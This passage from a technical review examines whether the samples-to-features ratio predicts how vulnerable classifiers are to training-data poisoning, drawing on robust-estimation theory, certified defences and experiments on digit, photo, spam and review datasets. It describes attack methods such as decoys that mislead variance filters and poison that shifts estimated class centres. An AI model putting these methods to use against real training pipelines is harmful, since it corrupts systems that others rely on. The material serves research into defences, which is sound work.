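ignoring constants. More clean samples reduce only the second term. The two terms are equal when n = d/ε², which at 5% poisoning is about 314,000 samples for 784 features and 21,600 for 54.

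This condition constrains only the samples-to-features ratio, n/d, which must equal 1/ε². The required ratio is 400 at 5% poisoning and 10,000 at 1%. Sampling noise is the larger problem until n/d reaches the required ratio, after which more clean data barely help. Paudice and colleagues' two classifiers had ratios of 1.02 and 3.7, far below the required ratio.

In the worked example, nearly all the damage at high ratios comes from the choice of algorithm. At 10% poisoning and 784 features, the averaging classifier misclassified 97% of new examples even with 8,000 clean samples. With ample data, an estimator with three times the unavoidable error would misclassify 2.5%, compared with 2.3% for a classifier using the exact μ.

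The unavoidable error is larger when the clean data have heavier tails than a Gaussian, because poisoned points can look like rare clean ones. But a learner needs fewer samples to reach that error, because the target is less precise. The table gives the rates from a survey by Diakonikolas and Kane, without constants or logarithmic factors. The survey defines ε as a share of all the data, which makes little difference at 5%.

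| Assumption about the clean data | Unavoidable error | Its size at ε = 5% | Samples per feature to reach it | Samples for 784 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ε | 0.05 | 400 | 314,000 |
| Bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.11 | 89 | 70,000 |
| Bounded variance | √ε | 0.22 | 20 | 16,000 |

Estimating how the features vary together takes far more data than estimating their centre. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives an algorithm that does so for poisoned Gaussian data with about d²/ε² samples, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. At 5% poisoning, that is about 1.2 million samples for 54 features and 246 million for 784. Doubling the number of features quadruples the number of samples needed, so keeping n/d fixed is not enough for this task.

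### Finding the poisoned direction

The first estimators to reach an error of order ε took time exponential in the number of features. In 2016, two groups found efficient alternatives. One group, Diakonikolas and colleagues, looked for directions of unusually large variance.

Diakonikolas and Kane calculate how much variance an attack must add. To move the average by δ in some direction, a fraction ε of poisoned points must lie on average δ/ε out in that direction, which adds at least ε(δ/ε)², or δ²/ε, to the variance there. The attack that removed 1.4 units of signal in the worked example adds 39 to a variance that should be 1. Poisoned points that scatter in random directions avoid detection, but they largely cancel out, so leaving them in does little harm.

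The filter that Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues tested repeats four steps:

1. Compute the average and the covariance of the data, and find the direction with the largest variance.
2. If that variance is close to what clean data would produce, return the average.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the centre along that direction, and find a distance beyond which there are more points than clean data would allow.
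4. Discard the points beyond that distance and start again.

The filter removes some clean points, but its cutoff ensures that it removes more poisoned points than clean ones. A direct implementation of the original 2016 version removed no outliers in many realistic cases because its thresholds were too conservative. The 2017 version tunes its thresholds to the data. In tests with 10% poisoning, 100 to 400 features and 1,000 samples per feature, it was almost as accurate as an average of the clean points alone, while the errors of the plain average and the geometric median grew with the number of features.

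When samples are scarce, filtering out poisoned data can also remove genuine data. In a test on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, a filter removed most of the planted noise, but also the real data of some people from Turkey and eastern Europe. The dataset had only four people from Turkey, and a small group of genuine examples can look just like a small group of poisoned ones.

Scarce data also make poisoning harder to detect. With 800 clean examples and 784 features, chance alone raises the measured variance in some directions from 1 to about 4. A poisoned cluster that moves the average by 0.3 adds only 1.8 to the variance in its direction, too little to stand out. In the worked example, such a shift would raise the error from 3.7% to 4.2%. The full attack, which raised the error to 15.0%, would still be easy to detect if the clean variance is known to be 1.

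An attacker can also place a few decoys far out on opposite sides of the centre, which creates a direction of high variance without moving the average, and put the harmful points in another direction. The algorithm in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) deals with this by not relying on the single most variable direction. It first discards points too far from the centre to be clean, then splits the space into a more variable half and a less variable half. The poison cannot have moved the average much in the less variable half, so the algorithm accepts the average there. It repeats the procedure on the other half until one dimension is left, where it takes a median. With 784 features, this takes about ten rounds.

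For spherical Gaussian data, the resulting error is of order ε√(log d). Going from 54 features to 784 multiplies it by only 1.3.

### The minimum error in classification

Learning theorists found a similar minimum for classifiers without assuming Gaussian data. In Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, each training example has a probability η of coming from an adversary who knows the learner's algorithm and has unlimited computing power. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, credits Kearns and Li with showing that the best guaranteed error is η/(1 − η) for a learner whose classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. Since η is a share of all the data, η/(1 − η) equals ε.

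Suppose 50 of 1,000 clean training examples are copies of one rare input, all with the same label, and an attacker adds 50 more copies with the opposite label. The learner sees 50 copies with each label and can't tell which label is true. If it guesses wrong, it misclassifies the 5% of test examples that have this input. With ten times as much data and the same poisoned fraction ε, it sees 500 copies with each label and still can't tell which is true.

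Predicting by coin toss each time the rare input appears would halve the worst case to 2.5%. Blanc proves that learners can achieve this halving in general, with a number of samples proportional to the complexity of the classifier family.

Random errors are much less harmful than adversarial ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recalls that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy when labels are flipped randomly at any rate below one half. Enough data can therefore overcome random label noise, but not an adversary who controls a fixed share of the sample.

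The minimum also gives a benchmark for the digit experiment. Suppose a learner picks the linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the poisoned training set. The best classifier for clean data makes at most εn mistakes on the poisoned points, so the learner's choice makes at most εn more mistakes than that classifier on the clean points. With ample data, its test error is therefore at most ε above the best possible. At 20% poisoning, this limit is 20 percentage points, but the digit classifier's error rose by 35.4, so at least 15 of those points came from the training method or the shortage of data. The spam filter's error rose by much less than the limit at 20% poisoning, and at 5% both classifiers' increases were close to it. The benchmark is hard to reach in practice, because finding the linear classifier with the fewest training mistakes is computationally intractable in general.

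How much data a learner needs to approach the minimum depends on the VC dimension of its family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with a bias, it is d + 1, so 55 for the spam filter and 785 for the digit classifier. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner aiming for error a needs at least on the order of

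$$\frac{a}{\Delta^2} + \frac{D}{\Delta}$$

examples, where D is the VC dimension and Δ is how far the noise rate η lies below the highest rate at which error a is possible. For a = 5% and Δ = 1 percentage point, this comes to about 6,000 examples for spam and 79,000 for digits, or roughly 100 per feature in both cases. The samples-to-features ratio thus limits how closely a learner can approach the minimum, while ε sets the minimum itself.

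### Attacks on a single test point

The number of features matters more when the attacker knows which test example to target. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) let the attacker see the training set and the test point, then replace a fraction η of the training examples. They measure the probability that the attacker can make the learner misclassify a randomly drawn test point. If some classifier in the family is always right on clean data, the lowest achievable error is of order ηD.

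A small example shows where the factor D comes from. An attacker can replace ten of 1,000 training examples, and twenty rare inputs each have a probability of 0.5%, so each appears about five times in the training set. If the attacker doesn't know the test point, they can relabel all the copies of only two rare inputs, which affects 1% of test examples. An attacker who knows the test point can relabel whichever rare input it is, so all twenty are vulnerable, and together they make up 10% of test examples. A family with VC dimension D can give up to D such inputs independent labels, so the learner can't use the labels of some to infer the labels of the others.

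The upper limit on the error holds for every data distribution, but the matching lower limit holds only for specially constructed ones, and Hanneke and colleagues prove it only for errors up to 1%. Neither limit depends on n as long as the attacker can change at least one example, so extra clean data do not improve the worst case when the poisoned fraction is fixed. If the attacker instead has a fixed number of points k, the poisoned fraction is k/n and the limit becomes k(d + 1)/n, roughly k divided by the samples-to-features ratio.

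If we ignore constants, ηD reaches 100% when the attacker controls 1.8% of the data in the spam task or 0.13% in the digit task. The result gives no guarantee for either task above these levels, and all the poisoned fractions in Paudice and colleagues' experiments are above them.

Tasks are harder to defend when no classifier in the family is perfect. A targeted attacker can then force any deterministic learner to at least twice the best classifier's error on some distributions. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) show in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that a randomized learner can do better. Its error exceeds the best classifier's by order √(ηD), up to logarithmic factors. If ηD is 1%, its square root is 10%.

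Hanneke and colleagues reach the error of order ηD on noise-free tasks by splitting the training set into about 7ηn blocks, training a separate classifier on each, and taking a majority vote. Each poisoned example affects only one block, so the attacker controls at most a seventh of the votes. Each block has about 1/(7η) examples, enough for a family with VC dimension D to reach an error of about 7ηD. But a majority vote of linear classifiers is not a linear classifier, and for learners that must produce a single one, the best error bound Hanneke and colleagues could prove grows as d³η.

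### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, measure a learner's needs in clean samples instead of VC dimension. For a given test input, let m be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can predict the correct label with a fixed probability, such as 90%. They conjecture that a learner trained on n examples can withstand at most on the order of n/m poisoned points. An attacker who knows the data distribution and can insert and remove more examples than that could reduce any learner to guessing on that input. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their training data.

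If n/m of the n examples are bad, a random draw of m examples contains one bad example on average. Intuitively, then, a learner that needs m good examples can't count on finding a clean set.

Two simple cases fit exactly. In one, the examples form perfect clusters, and the learner only has to learn the label of each of the K clusters. It needs on the order of K examples, and an attacker can defeat it by poisoning a fraction of order 1/K of the training data. In the other, each of M possible inputs has an unrelated label, so the learner has to memorise every label, and the same result holds with M in place of K.

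Voting over separate shards of the training set reaches the conjectured limit up to a constant factor. Suppose m is 100 and the training set has n = 10,000 examples. The learner assigns each example to one of 100 shards by a fixed rule that depends only on that example, and trains one model per shard. Inserting or removing an example changes at most one model. If 90 models vote for the correct label and 10 for another, the attacker has to change at least 40 models to overturn the result. That takes at least 40 insertions or removals, a substantial share of n/m = 100.

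This suggests that learners that need less data make better defences. Wang and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic-sign photographs by training with more varied distortions of each image. The models reached the same accuracy with half the images on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of them on traffic signs, so the researchers could divide the data into more, smaller shards. At similar accuracy, the vote provably withstood roughly twice as many poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on traffic signs.

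The conjecture is the closest formal version of the samples-to-features rule. A linear classifier with no further structure to exploit needs a number of samples, m, roughly proportional to the number of features, d, so the number of poisoned points it can tolerate, n/m, is roughly proportional to n/d. As a fraction of the n training samples, however, the tolerable amount is 1/m, which depends on the number of features and not on n.

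It also concerns individual test points, and m can differ greatly between them. Wang and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a 1 is usually easier to learn than a 6, 8 or 9. The digit classifier got more than 96% of clean images right with only about one training example per feature, so most test images must have needed far fewer samples than a rule based on 784 features would suggest.

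Wang and colleagues also count spherical Gaussian classes among their proved cases, but their proof is incomplete. They show that a learner needs at least on the order of K/Δ clean examples, and that poisoning a fraction of order Δ/K defeats any learner. Here K is the number of classes, and Δ is a statistical distance that is smaller when the test input is almost as close to another class centre as to its own. To confirm the conjecture, they would also have to show that K/Δ examples are enough, but the worked example needs more.

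With 784 features and |μ| = 2 in that setting, multiplying each training example by its label and projecting it onto the direction of a typical test example gives values with a mean of only 4/28, or 0.14, and a standard deviation of 1. The averaging classifier predicts correctly when the average of these values over the training set is positive, which happens 84% of the time with 49 clean examples. That makes m about 49, or d/16, so the conjecture implies that poisoning about 2% of the data is enough to defeat any learner. But with ample clean data, a learner that uses the median of these values instead of the average would still be right until ε reached 11%.

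With a million features, the conjecture's limit is 0.0016%, while the median tolerates 0.32%, 200 times as much. This ratio grows with the number of features, so no single constant can make the conjecture hold in this model. The tolerable fraction falls as 1/√d, as Hoang's threshold does, not as 1/d.

Shard voting itself still works well here, because taking the sign of this median is the same as voting with one example per shard. Each vote is correct only 56% of the time, but the majority is reliable when there are enough votes. The best shards here are much too small to train an accurate classifier.

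### Evasion attacks

Sample size also matters for robustness to evasion attacks, which alter test inputs. Schmidt and colleagues set the scatter in their Gaussian model so that one training example was enough for high ordinary accuracy. They proved that any learning algorithm needs about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to produce a classifier that withstands a small change to each of the d features. For 784 features, √d is 28. In 2019, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the extra examples in this model do not need labels, because the learner can label them with a classifier trained on the few labelled ones. Unlabelled data can also help against poisoning if the learner can trust them. Blanc shows that when the attacker can choose which training examples to corrupt, a clean unlabelled sample lowers the best achievable error from 1.5η to η.

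## Does the ratio predict which datasets are vulnerable?

General limits on learning don't show which real datasets are easy to poison, but *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates a limit on the damage poisoning can do for one dataset at a time. These limits differ widely between datasets, so they can be used to test whether the samples-to-features rule predicts which datasets are vulnerable.

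### A certificate for one dataset

In their setting, the defender first discards every training point outside a feasible set F, such as points too far from the centre of their class, and then trains a linear classifier with the hinge loss on the remaining points. The attacker can put poisoned points anywhere inside F.

The trained weights ŵ minimise the total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so no other weights w have a lower total. The clean loss at ŵ is therefore at most the clean loss at w plus whatever the poisoned points cost at w. That cost cannot exceed ε times the loss of the worst point in F:

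$$L_{\text{clean}}(\hat{w}) \;\le\; L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(w;\, x, y).$$

This is true for every w, so Steinhardt and colleagues search for the w that gives the lowest bound. Suppose some classifier has an average clean loss of 0.03 and no point in F gives it a loss above 0.2. Then 30% poisoning cannot push the clean loss of the classifier trained on the poisoned data above 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09, wherever the attacker puts the points. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the trained classifier gets at most 9% of the clean examples wrong.

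The same search produces an attack. At each step, it finds the point in F with the highest loss under the current weights, adds it to the poisoned set, and adjusts the weights to lower the bound. The loss this attack causes gets closer to the bound as the number of poisoned points grows. In the same tests, gradient-based search like that used by Paudice and colleagues did less damage.

The certificate relies on two approximations, that the filter discards no clean points that matter and that the clean training loss is close to the test loss. When samples are few relative to features, overfitting makes it doubtful that the two losses are close. By treating them as close, the method leaves out part of the effect that the ratio is supposed to measure.

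### Two image datasets and two text datasets

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an ideal filter on two image datasets. The filter uses the true centre of each class, which no real defender knows. MNIST 1-7 contains all 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7, with 784 features, so it has 16.6 samples per feature. Dogfish contains 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. A pretrained neural network, Inception-v3, converts each photograph into 2,048 features, so Dogfish has 0.88 samples per feature. Even with ε at 30%, no attack they tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset. The certified worst-case error was 7% for MNIST 1-7 and 10% for Dogfish.

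Text was much easier to attack than images. The IMDB dataset has 25,000 film reviews and 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, a ratio of 0.28. Poisoning at 3% raised the error from 12% to 23%, a factor of 1.9, even though every poisoned review had to pass the ideal filter. The Enron spam dataset, with 4,137 emails and about 5,100 words, has a ratio of about 0.81 and was also far more vulnerable.

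Dogfish does not fit the rule well. It has fewer samples per feature than the digit task that Paudice and colleagues found fragile, and about as many as Enron. However, the digit classifier had no filter, and an ideal filter is most effective when the classes are far apart, because it keeps poisoned points near the correct class. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute IMDB's vulnerability to its many irrelevant words, which enlarge the feasible set without moving the classes apart. Their explanation does not involve the number of reviews.

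Later attacks did more damage to Dogfish. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* reports an increase from 1% to 8% with ε at only 3%, although MNIST 1-7 barely changed. The filters in that test were looser and had to estimate the class centres from poisoned data. The attack also directly targeted the loss on the test images, whereas the attack paired with the certificate targets the training loss. The two losses can diverge when there are more features than samples.

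### Poisoning the filter

A real defender has to estimate the class centres from training data that includes the poison. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets when ε was at most 5%. At 30%, an attack designed to mislead the filter raised the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST 1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The poisoned points shift the estimated centre of a class, which tilts the line between the two centres. The filter uses this line to judge what is normal, so it accepts points that an ideal filter would have rejected.

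The samples-to-features rule predicts the wrong order for MNIST 1-7 and Dogfish. MNIST 1-7 has 19 times as many samples per feature, but its error rose by 39 percentage points, compared with 21 for Dogfish. A large sample gives little protection against this attack because, at a fixed poisoning fraction ε, poison shifts an average by the same amount however many clean samples there are.

The measured damage also depends heavily on the method used to search for an attack. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* describes a more general attack that, at the same 30% on MNIST 1-7, raised the error by only 1.1 points. Updating the attack as the filter shifted increased this to 7.5 points, still far below 39. A dataset may therefore look robust only because stronger attacks have not been tried on it.

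### Spam and film reviews against common filters

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* limthe attacker to 3% poisoning in its main experiments. The attacks had to evade five common types of filter, each of which was then tested separately. IMDB has about a third as many samples per feature as Enron, but its error rose less. Enron's error rose from 3% to 24%, which is 21 percentage points or about eightfold. IMDB's rose from 12% to 29%, which is 17 percentage points or 2.4 times.

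The ten-digit version of MNIST has 60,000 images, or 76.5 per feature. Its error rose by a factor of 1.8, from 7.5% to 13.7%, while the error on MNIST 1-7 hardly changed despite having fewer images per feature. But the ten-digit classifier has ten times as many weights as the two-digit one. It therefore has fewer samples per weight, 7.7 compared with 16.6, which matches the prediction that it would be more vulnerable.

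On Enron, strengthening the penalty generally made the attacks more damaging when the defender filtered by distance from the class centre. A stronger penalty should have helped if the damage came from overfitting, so the authors conclude that their attacks were not exploiting overfitting. They suggest that a heavily penalised classifier cannot fit both the clean points and the poison, so it gives up accuracy on the clean ones.

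In the worked example, a very heavy penalty makes the weights so small that no example gets a confident score, so every example pulls on the weights at full strength. The hinge-loss classifier then becomes the averaging classifier, which has no defence against distant points. The penalty protects against sampling noise but does not reduce the poison's pull on the average.

Demontis and colleagues had instead found in 2019 that weaker penalties made attacks more effective. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that they used no filter and trained on few images relative to features, for example 500 images of 784 pixels. That ratio, 0.64, is not much below Enron's 0.81, so the missing filter seems the more likely reason for the different result.

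Part of the damage on Enron came from the attacker's knowledge of the test emails. When the attacker had only the training data, the strongest attack raised the error to 19.0% instead of 23.7%, so about three quarters of the increase remained. A weaker attack lost about half its effect.

### Separation, spread and the size of the feasible set

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* leaves open why some datasets are so much easier to attack, and speculates that Enron and IMDB have more features and less separable classes. Suya and colleagues turned this kind of explanation into measurements. They train a classifier on clean data and look at the scores $w^\top x$ that it gives. They define three quantities:

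- Separation (Sep) is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- Spread (SD) is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, with the variances of the two classes averaged according to their frequency.
- Size is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that any point in the feasible set can have.

Doubling w doubles all three without changing any prediction, so they compare datasets by the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. High values should mean low vulnerability. With the hinge loss, their main theorem says that the error under the best possible attack is at most

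$$L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \varepsilon\,(1 + \text{Size}).$$

This is the certificate's inequality evaluated at the clean classifier's weights. Good separation and low spread keep the first term small, and a small feasible set keeps the second small.

In the worked example, with poisoned points up to r from the origin, Sep/SD is 2|μ| and Sep/Size is |μ|/r. Sep/Size equals the poisoned fraction at which the averaging classifier flips. If the same held for the real datasets, then by their measured values the classifier would flip at 23% for MNIST 1-7, 5% for Dogfish and 1% for Enron. Enron was the dataset on which accuracy collapsed, but its error stayed below one half at 3% poisoning, and the experiments did not use averaging classifiers.

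The table adds n/d to their results for linear support vector machines at 3% poisoning. Defenders used a filter only in the IMDB test, whose result Suya and colleagues took from earlier work. "Filtered Enron" is the Enron dataset without the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary. The size of the Adult census dataset comes from *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020), and the sizes of the last two digit pairs are the standard MNIST counts.

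| Dataset | n | d | n/d | Sep/SD | Sep/Size | Clean error | Poisoned error | Multiplier | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15,682 | 57 | 275 | 9.65 | 0.33 | 21.5% | 24.7% | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 16.6 | 6.25 | 0.23 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 11,867 | 784 | 15.1 | 6.92 | 0.24 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 10 | 2.7 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 11,791 | 784 | 15.0 | 4.44 | 0.14 | 4.3% | 10.9% | 2.5 | 6.6 |
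| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 0.88 | 5.14 | 0.05 | 0.8% | 8.7% | 11 | 7.9 |
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | 0.81 | 1.18 | 0.01 | 2.9% | 34.8% | 12 | 31.9 |
| Filtered Enron | about 4,010 | 5,116 | 0.78 | 1.18 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 33.3% | about 170 | 33.1 |
| IMDB (with filters) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 0.28 | 2.57 | 0.002 | 11.9% | 31.0% | 2.6 | 19.1 |

The samples-to-features ratio (n/d) predicts damage surprisingly well, but so do Sep/SD, Sep/Size and the number of features alone. Each puts the seven datasets attacked without a filter in roughly the right order of damage in percentage points, with a rank correlation between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. With only seven datasets, three of them made from the same digits and two from the same emails, these results are too close to show which measure best explains the damage.

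The ratio predicts vulnerability slightly better when damage is measured by the error multiplier. The three unfiltered datasets with fewer samples than features have the highest multipliers, the digit pairs come next, and Adult is last. But much of this ordering comes from differences in clean error, which ranges from 0.2% for Filtered Enron to 21.5% for Adult.

The separation measure also has problems. Adult's Sep/SD of 9.65, the best in the table, excludes the test examples that the clean classifier gets wrong. With those included, it falls to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15, although poisoning did ten times as much damage to Enron. Suya and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that error can only increase on examples that were classified correctly to begin with. Enron's Sep/SD of 1.18 is odd too. If its scores followed two normal distributions, that value would mean a clean error of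 about 28%, but the actual error is 2.9%. A few emails with extreme scores have probably inflated the spread.

The theory behind these measures does not count against n/d either, because Suya and colleagues derive their bound for unlimited training data, where there is no sampling noise and n cannot appear in the bound. They also prove that the best attack on a finite sample approaches the best attack on unlimited data as the sample grows, but a dataset with fewer samples than features may be a long way from that limit.

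### Holding the ratio fixed

Some datasets have almost the same ratio but suffer very different damage. The digit datasets 6 vs. 9 and 4 vs. 9 have the same pixels and nearly the same number of images, so neither n nor d can explain why the attack added more points to the error on 4 vs. 9. A 4 looks more like a 9 than a 6 does, and both of Suya and colleagues' measures reflect this.

Suya and colleagues also kept n and d fixed on MNIST 1-7 and let the attacker use pixel values above the normal maximum of 1. Such images could not exist, but allowing them enlarges the feasible set without changing the clean data. As the maximum rose from 1 to 10, Sep/Size fell from 0.23 to 0.02 and the error added by poisoning grew from 2.4 to 15.6 points, so the poisoned error went from 3 to 14 times the clean error.

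In a second test, they replaced images far from the decision boundary with repeated copies of images close to it. With 30% of the data replaced, Sep/SD fell to 4.55 and Sep/Size to 0.12, and the attack added 8.1 points. All three numbers are close to those for 4 and 9. Making 1s and 7s as hard to separate as 4s and 9s made them about as easy to poison. The copies reduce the number of distinct images by at most 30%, which changes the ratio only slightly.

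A third test used linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, with features computed by neural networks trained for different lengths of time. Better features raised both Sep/SD and Sep/Size and reduced the damage, and each measure had a correlation of −0.98 with the damage. The networks' training data had included images of trucks and ships. When those images were left out, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size.

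With a filter in place, Enron and Dogfish have nearly the same Sep/Size, 0.11 and 0.12, and their samples-to-features ratios are also close. Yet 3% poisoning added 25.6 points to Enron's error and, according to Suya and colleagues, only 4.3 to Dogfish's. The two still differ in separation relative to spread, which is 1.18 for Enron and 5.14 for Dogfish.

### Does the ratio add anything?

Comparing two datasets with similar separation and feasible sets but different ratios helps show whether the ratio matters by itself. MNIST 1-7, with pixel values up to 5, and Dogfish are close to such a pair. Both have a Sep/Size of 0.05, and their Sep/SD values are 6.25 and 5.14, respectively, but MNIST 1-7 has 19 times as many samples per feature. The attack added 7.8 points to the error on MNIST 1-7 and 7.9 to the error on Dogfish, with multipliers of 7.5 and 11. This comparison suggests that n/d adds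 very little predictive value beyond separation and feasible-set size.

The attackers in these tests could see the test images, and on Dogfish they exploited this. At 3% poisoning, the classifier's error was 31.8% on the test images but only 6.5% on the clean training images. Two poisoned images, about 0.1% of the training set, raised the test error from 0.8% to 9.5%. Suya and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images and the large number of features. They did not want to count it as general vulnerability, so the 7.9 points for Dogfish also take the training error into account.

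This can happen because, in a space of 2,048 dimensions, at least 248 independent directions are perpendicular to all 1,800 training images. An attacker can move the weights along these flat directions without making the classifier worse on the clean training data, and can choose movements that spoil its predictions on particular test images. On MNIST 1-7, the training images far outnumber the features, so an attacker has much less freedom to do this.

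The error on photographs that neither the classifier nor the attacker has seen probably lies between 6.5% and 31.8%. If it is near 6.5%, class separation and the feasible set explain the Dogfish result without the ratio. If it is near 31.8%, Dogfish is about as vulnerable as Enron despite its well-separated classes, and scarce data would be the obvious reason. Testing the poisoned classifier on a third set of photographs would show where the error falls. Paudice and colleagues kept the attacker's validation images separate from the test images, so their tenfold increase is not an artefact of the attacker having seen them.

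Another comparison of the same two image datasets also suggests that the ratio matters, but it has the same weakness. In the 2020 paper, Suya and colleagues counted the poisoned points needed to bring a support vector machine without a filter to about 10% error. They needed 32 points for Dogfish, or 1.8% of its training set, and 5,458 for MNIST 1-7, or 42%. The fractions differ by a factor of 24, close to the 19-fold difference in samples per feature. For logistic regression, however, the fractions were 3.4% and 16%, a factor of less than 5. The attackers again used test images to choose their target, and Dogfish also has the larger feasible set relative to its separation. The result still counts clearly against the idea that the absolute number of poisoned points decides the damage.

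### More training data with the same features

Changing only the number of training examples avoids comparing unlike datasets. In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) tested a neural network that tells 3s from 5s in this way. Their attack uses a second network to produce images that are labeled 5 and harm the classifier, but look ordinary enough to pass a filter. They replaced 20% of the training set with these images and varied its total size from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, raising the samples-to-features ratio from 1.3 to 12.8. The gap in error between the poisoned and clean networks shrank as the training set grew.

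The rule predicts this result. Dilution of the poison doesn't explain it, because the poisoned fraction stayed at 20% and the attacker had ten times as many images at the largest size. The paper attributes the result to learning becoming more stable with more data. The worked example gives the same result when the poison is too weak to reverse the signal, and images that have to pass for real 5s are weak poison. With 1,000 training images, even 40% poisoning only raised the error from 2.5% to a little over 12%. The test therefore provides little evidence about stronger attacks.

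It also cannot separate the effect of n/d from the effect of n, since every image had 784 pixels. And the number of pixels may be the wrong thing to count for a neural network. The network here had about 1.3 million weights, so even the largest training set had fewer than one example per hundred weights.

In the same paper, Muñoz-González and colleagues ran the attack on photographs of trainers and ankle boots, with the same number of pixels and training images as for the digits. The clean error was higher, 4.75% compared with 2.5%, which suggests that the classes were harder to separate, but the poison did less damage. Neither the ratio of samples to features nor the difficulty of separating the classes would have predicted this result. The researchers conclude that the shape of the classification problem matters as well as the distance between the classes.

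## Defences when samples are scarce

A defender can rarely collect ten times as much data and cannot control how far apart the classes are. The training procedure is easier to change. Regularising the model, using fewer features and filtering the training data can each limit the damage, but all three depend on quantities that are hard to estimate from a small sample.

### Retuning the penalty

Most of the attacks described so far kept the penalty strength λ constant, however much poison the attacker added, but a real defender might well retune it. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020) models a defender who retunes λ using a trusted validation set, a small batch of examples that the attacker can see but cannot alter.

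The learner fits its weights to the poisoned training data with a ridge penalty. The defender picks the λ that gives the lowest loss on the trusted set, and the attacker moves the poisoned points to make that same loss as high as possible:

$$\min_{\lambda}\; \max_{S_{\text{poison}}} L(S_{\text{val}}, \hat{w}) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\; L(S_{\text{train}} \cup S_{\text{poison}},\, w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}|w|^2.$$

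The strength is written as $e^{\lambda}$ in the paper, and the values below are the strength, not λ. In that formulation, the defender chooses λ before the attacker responds. In practice the defender tunes λ after the poison arrives, which if anything helps the defender.

To search for a solution, the researchers train the model for a fixed number of steps, then trace those steps backwards to work out how the final weights depended on λ and on each poisoned feature. They take a small gradient ascent step on the poisoned points and a small gradient descent step on λ, then train again.

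In a toy example with two features, 32 training points and one poisoned point, the poisoned point tilts the decision boundary a long way when there is no penalty, but barely moves it at λ = 20. When λ is retuned on the trusted set, its best value depends on where the poisoned point lies and is largest where an unpenalised classifier would suffer most.

The main tests used logistic regression with 512 training examples and 171 trusted ones. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) report the same tests in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*. The tasks were to distinguish the digits 0 and 8, T-shirts and pullovers from Fashion-MNIST (clothing photographs in MNIST's format), and dogs and fish with 2,048 features. Poisoned points replaced up to 85 of the training examples. At that maximum, ε is about 20%, and there are 0.54 clean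 samples per feature for the first two tasks and 0.21 for the third.

With almost no penalty, or with a λ chosen by cross-validation on clean data, the error climbed as the poison increased. A very heavy fixed penalty kept the error nearly flat, but at a higher level from the start. The retuned penalty did as well as the clean-data choice when there was no poison. Under attack its error rose moderately and then levelled off, close to that of the heavy penalty. The retuned λ grew with the poisoned fraction on all three tasks, reaching the order of 100 for digits, 400 for clothes and 4,000 for dogs and fish. (These values depend on how the loss is scaled, so the growth matters more than the size.)

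In their 2023 paper, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues repeated the exercise with 5,000 training examples and 500 or 1,000 trusted ones. This gave 6.4 training samples per feature for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 1.6 for colour photographs of aeroplanes and frogs. They replaced up to 35% of the training set, an ε of 54%. λ again rose and then levelled off. The lasso penalty protected the classifier about as well as ridge did.

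### How much a fixed penalty exaggerates

Both the earlier and the later papers call results with a fixed λ "overly pessimistic", but show the errors only in graphs. On the digit task with 512 examples, every error in the graph stays below 12.5%, so fixing λ added at most about 12 percentage points there. Paudice and colleagues' digit classifier lost 35.4 points at the same ε. It is unknown how much of that loss a retuned λ would have prevented.

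In the comparison, the retuning defender also has clean validation data, which was not available when λ was chosen for Paudice and colleagues' classifier. Some of the apparent exaggeration therefore comes from having trusted examples.

These graphs fit poorly with the samples-to-features rule. The 0-versus-8 classifier, with 0.54 clean samples per feature and almost no penalty, stayed below 12.5% error. Paudice and colleagues' classifier had about twice as many samples per feature, so under the rule it should have suffered less damage, but its error reached 39.1%. Differences in the digit pairs, the loss functions or the searches for poison could explain the gap. So could the 0-versus-8 classifier's training, which stopped after 200 passes over the data and so had an effect like a mild penalty.

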